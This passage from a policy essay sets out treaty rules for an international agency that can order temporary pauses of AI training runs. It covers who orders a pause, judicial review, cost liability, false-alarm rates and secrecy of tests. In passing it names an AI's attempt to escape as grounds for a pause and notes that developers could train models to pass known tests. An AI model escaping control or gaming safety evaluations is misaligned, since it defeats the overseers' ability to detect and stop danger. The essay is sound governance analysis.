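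Officials could order a pause under rules that governments had already agreed. The treaty would have to define which AI runs the agency covers and what evidence justifies a pause, such as an attempt to escape or a refusal to admit inspectors. It would also name the people who can give the order, require their financial interests to be published and limit how long the order lasts. Because the agency would have no police, each member's own law would have to make the order enforceable at once.

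| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| First day | Three of five commissioners, each from a different country, order a pause, and the company saves the model and stops training |
| Within three days | Judges hear the company and can cancel the order |
| Day 14 | The order expires unless the judges find enough evidence to extend it |
| Day 90 | The order expires unless governments extend it by a double majority |
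| Within six months | An independent reviewer publishes a report, and a parliamentary assembly questions the commissioners |

A pause can be temporary because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one. But a company renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose about $67 million during a 14-day pause. The treaty should specify in advance who covers that loss if the judges cancel the order. Otherwise, the commissioners may hesitate to order a justified pause because they are worried about who will pay.

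Commissioners will often be wrong when they order a pause. Suppose the world has 200 large training runs a year, one of them dangerous, and the agency's tests catch 90% of dangerous runs but also flag 5% of safe ones. If the agency paused every flagged run, it would pause about eleven a year, ten of them safe. If commissioners were dismissed for every mistake, soon nobody would be willing to give an order. Reviewers should instead ask whether the evidence met the standard at the time, and whether the commissioners treated companies from different countries alike. They should also examine decisions not to act, since those could be the worse mistakes.

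The standard also needs review. Every two years, a citizens' assembly could consider how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one dangerous run, and the governments could be required to vote on its answer. The agency's whole mandate could expire after, say, five years unless a double majority renewed it. No country could then end the mandate alone, though any country could still leave. A departing state should at least remain bound by any order already in force, and its notice period should be longer than the 90 days an emergency pause can last.

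The agency would have to protect the company's technical secrets, the identity of any employee who raised the alarm, and its own exact tests, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But it could tell the public within a day that it had stopped a training run, whose run it was, which rule it had used and how each commissioner had voted.

The company would be in a better position than Kadi was, because most of the evidence would come from its own computers. A tip from a rival government's spies would be harder to handle. The judges should see that evidence in full, and a lawyer with security clearance should be able to challenge it for the company. If the government refused to show the judges the evidence, they would have to ignore the tip, and the run could continue unless the inspectors had found evidence of their own.
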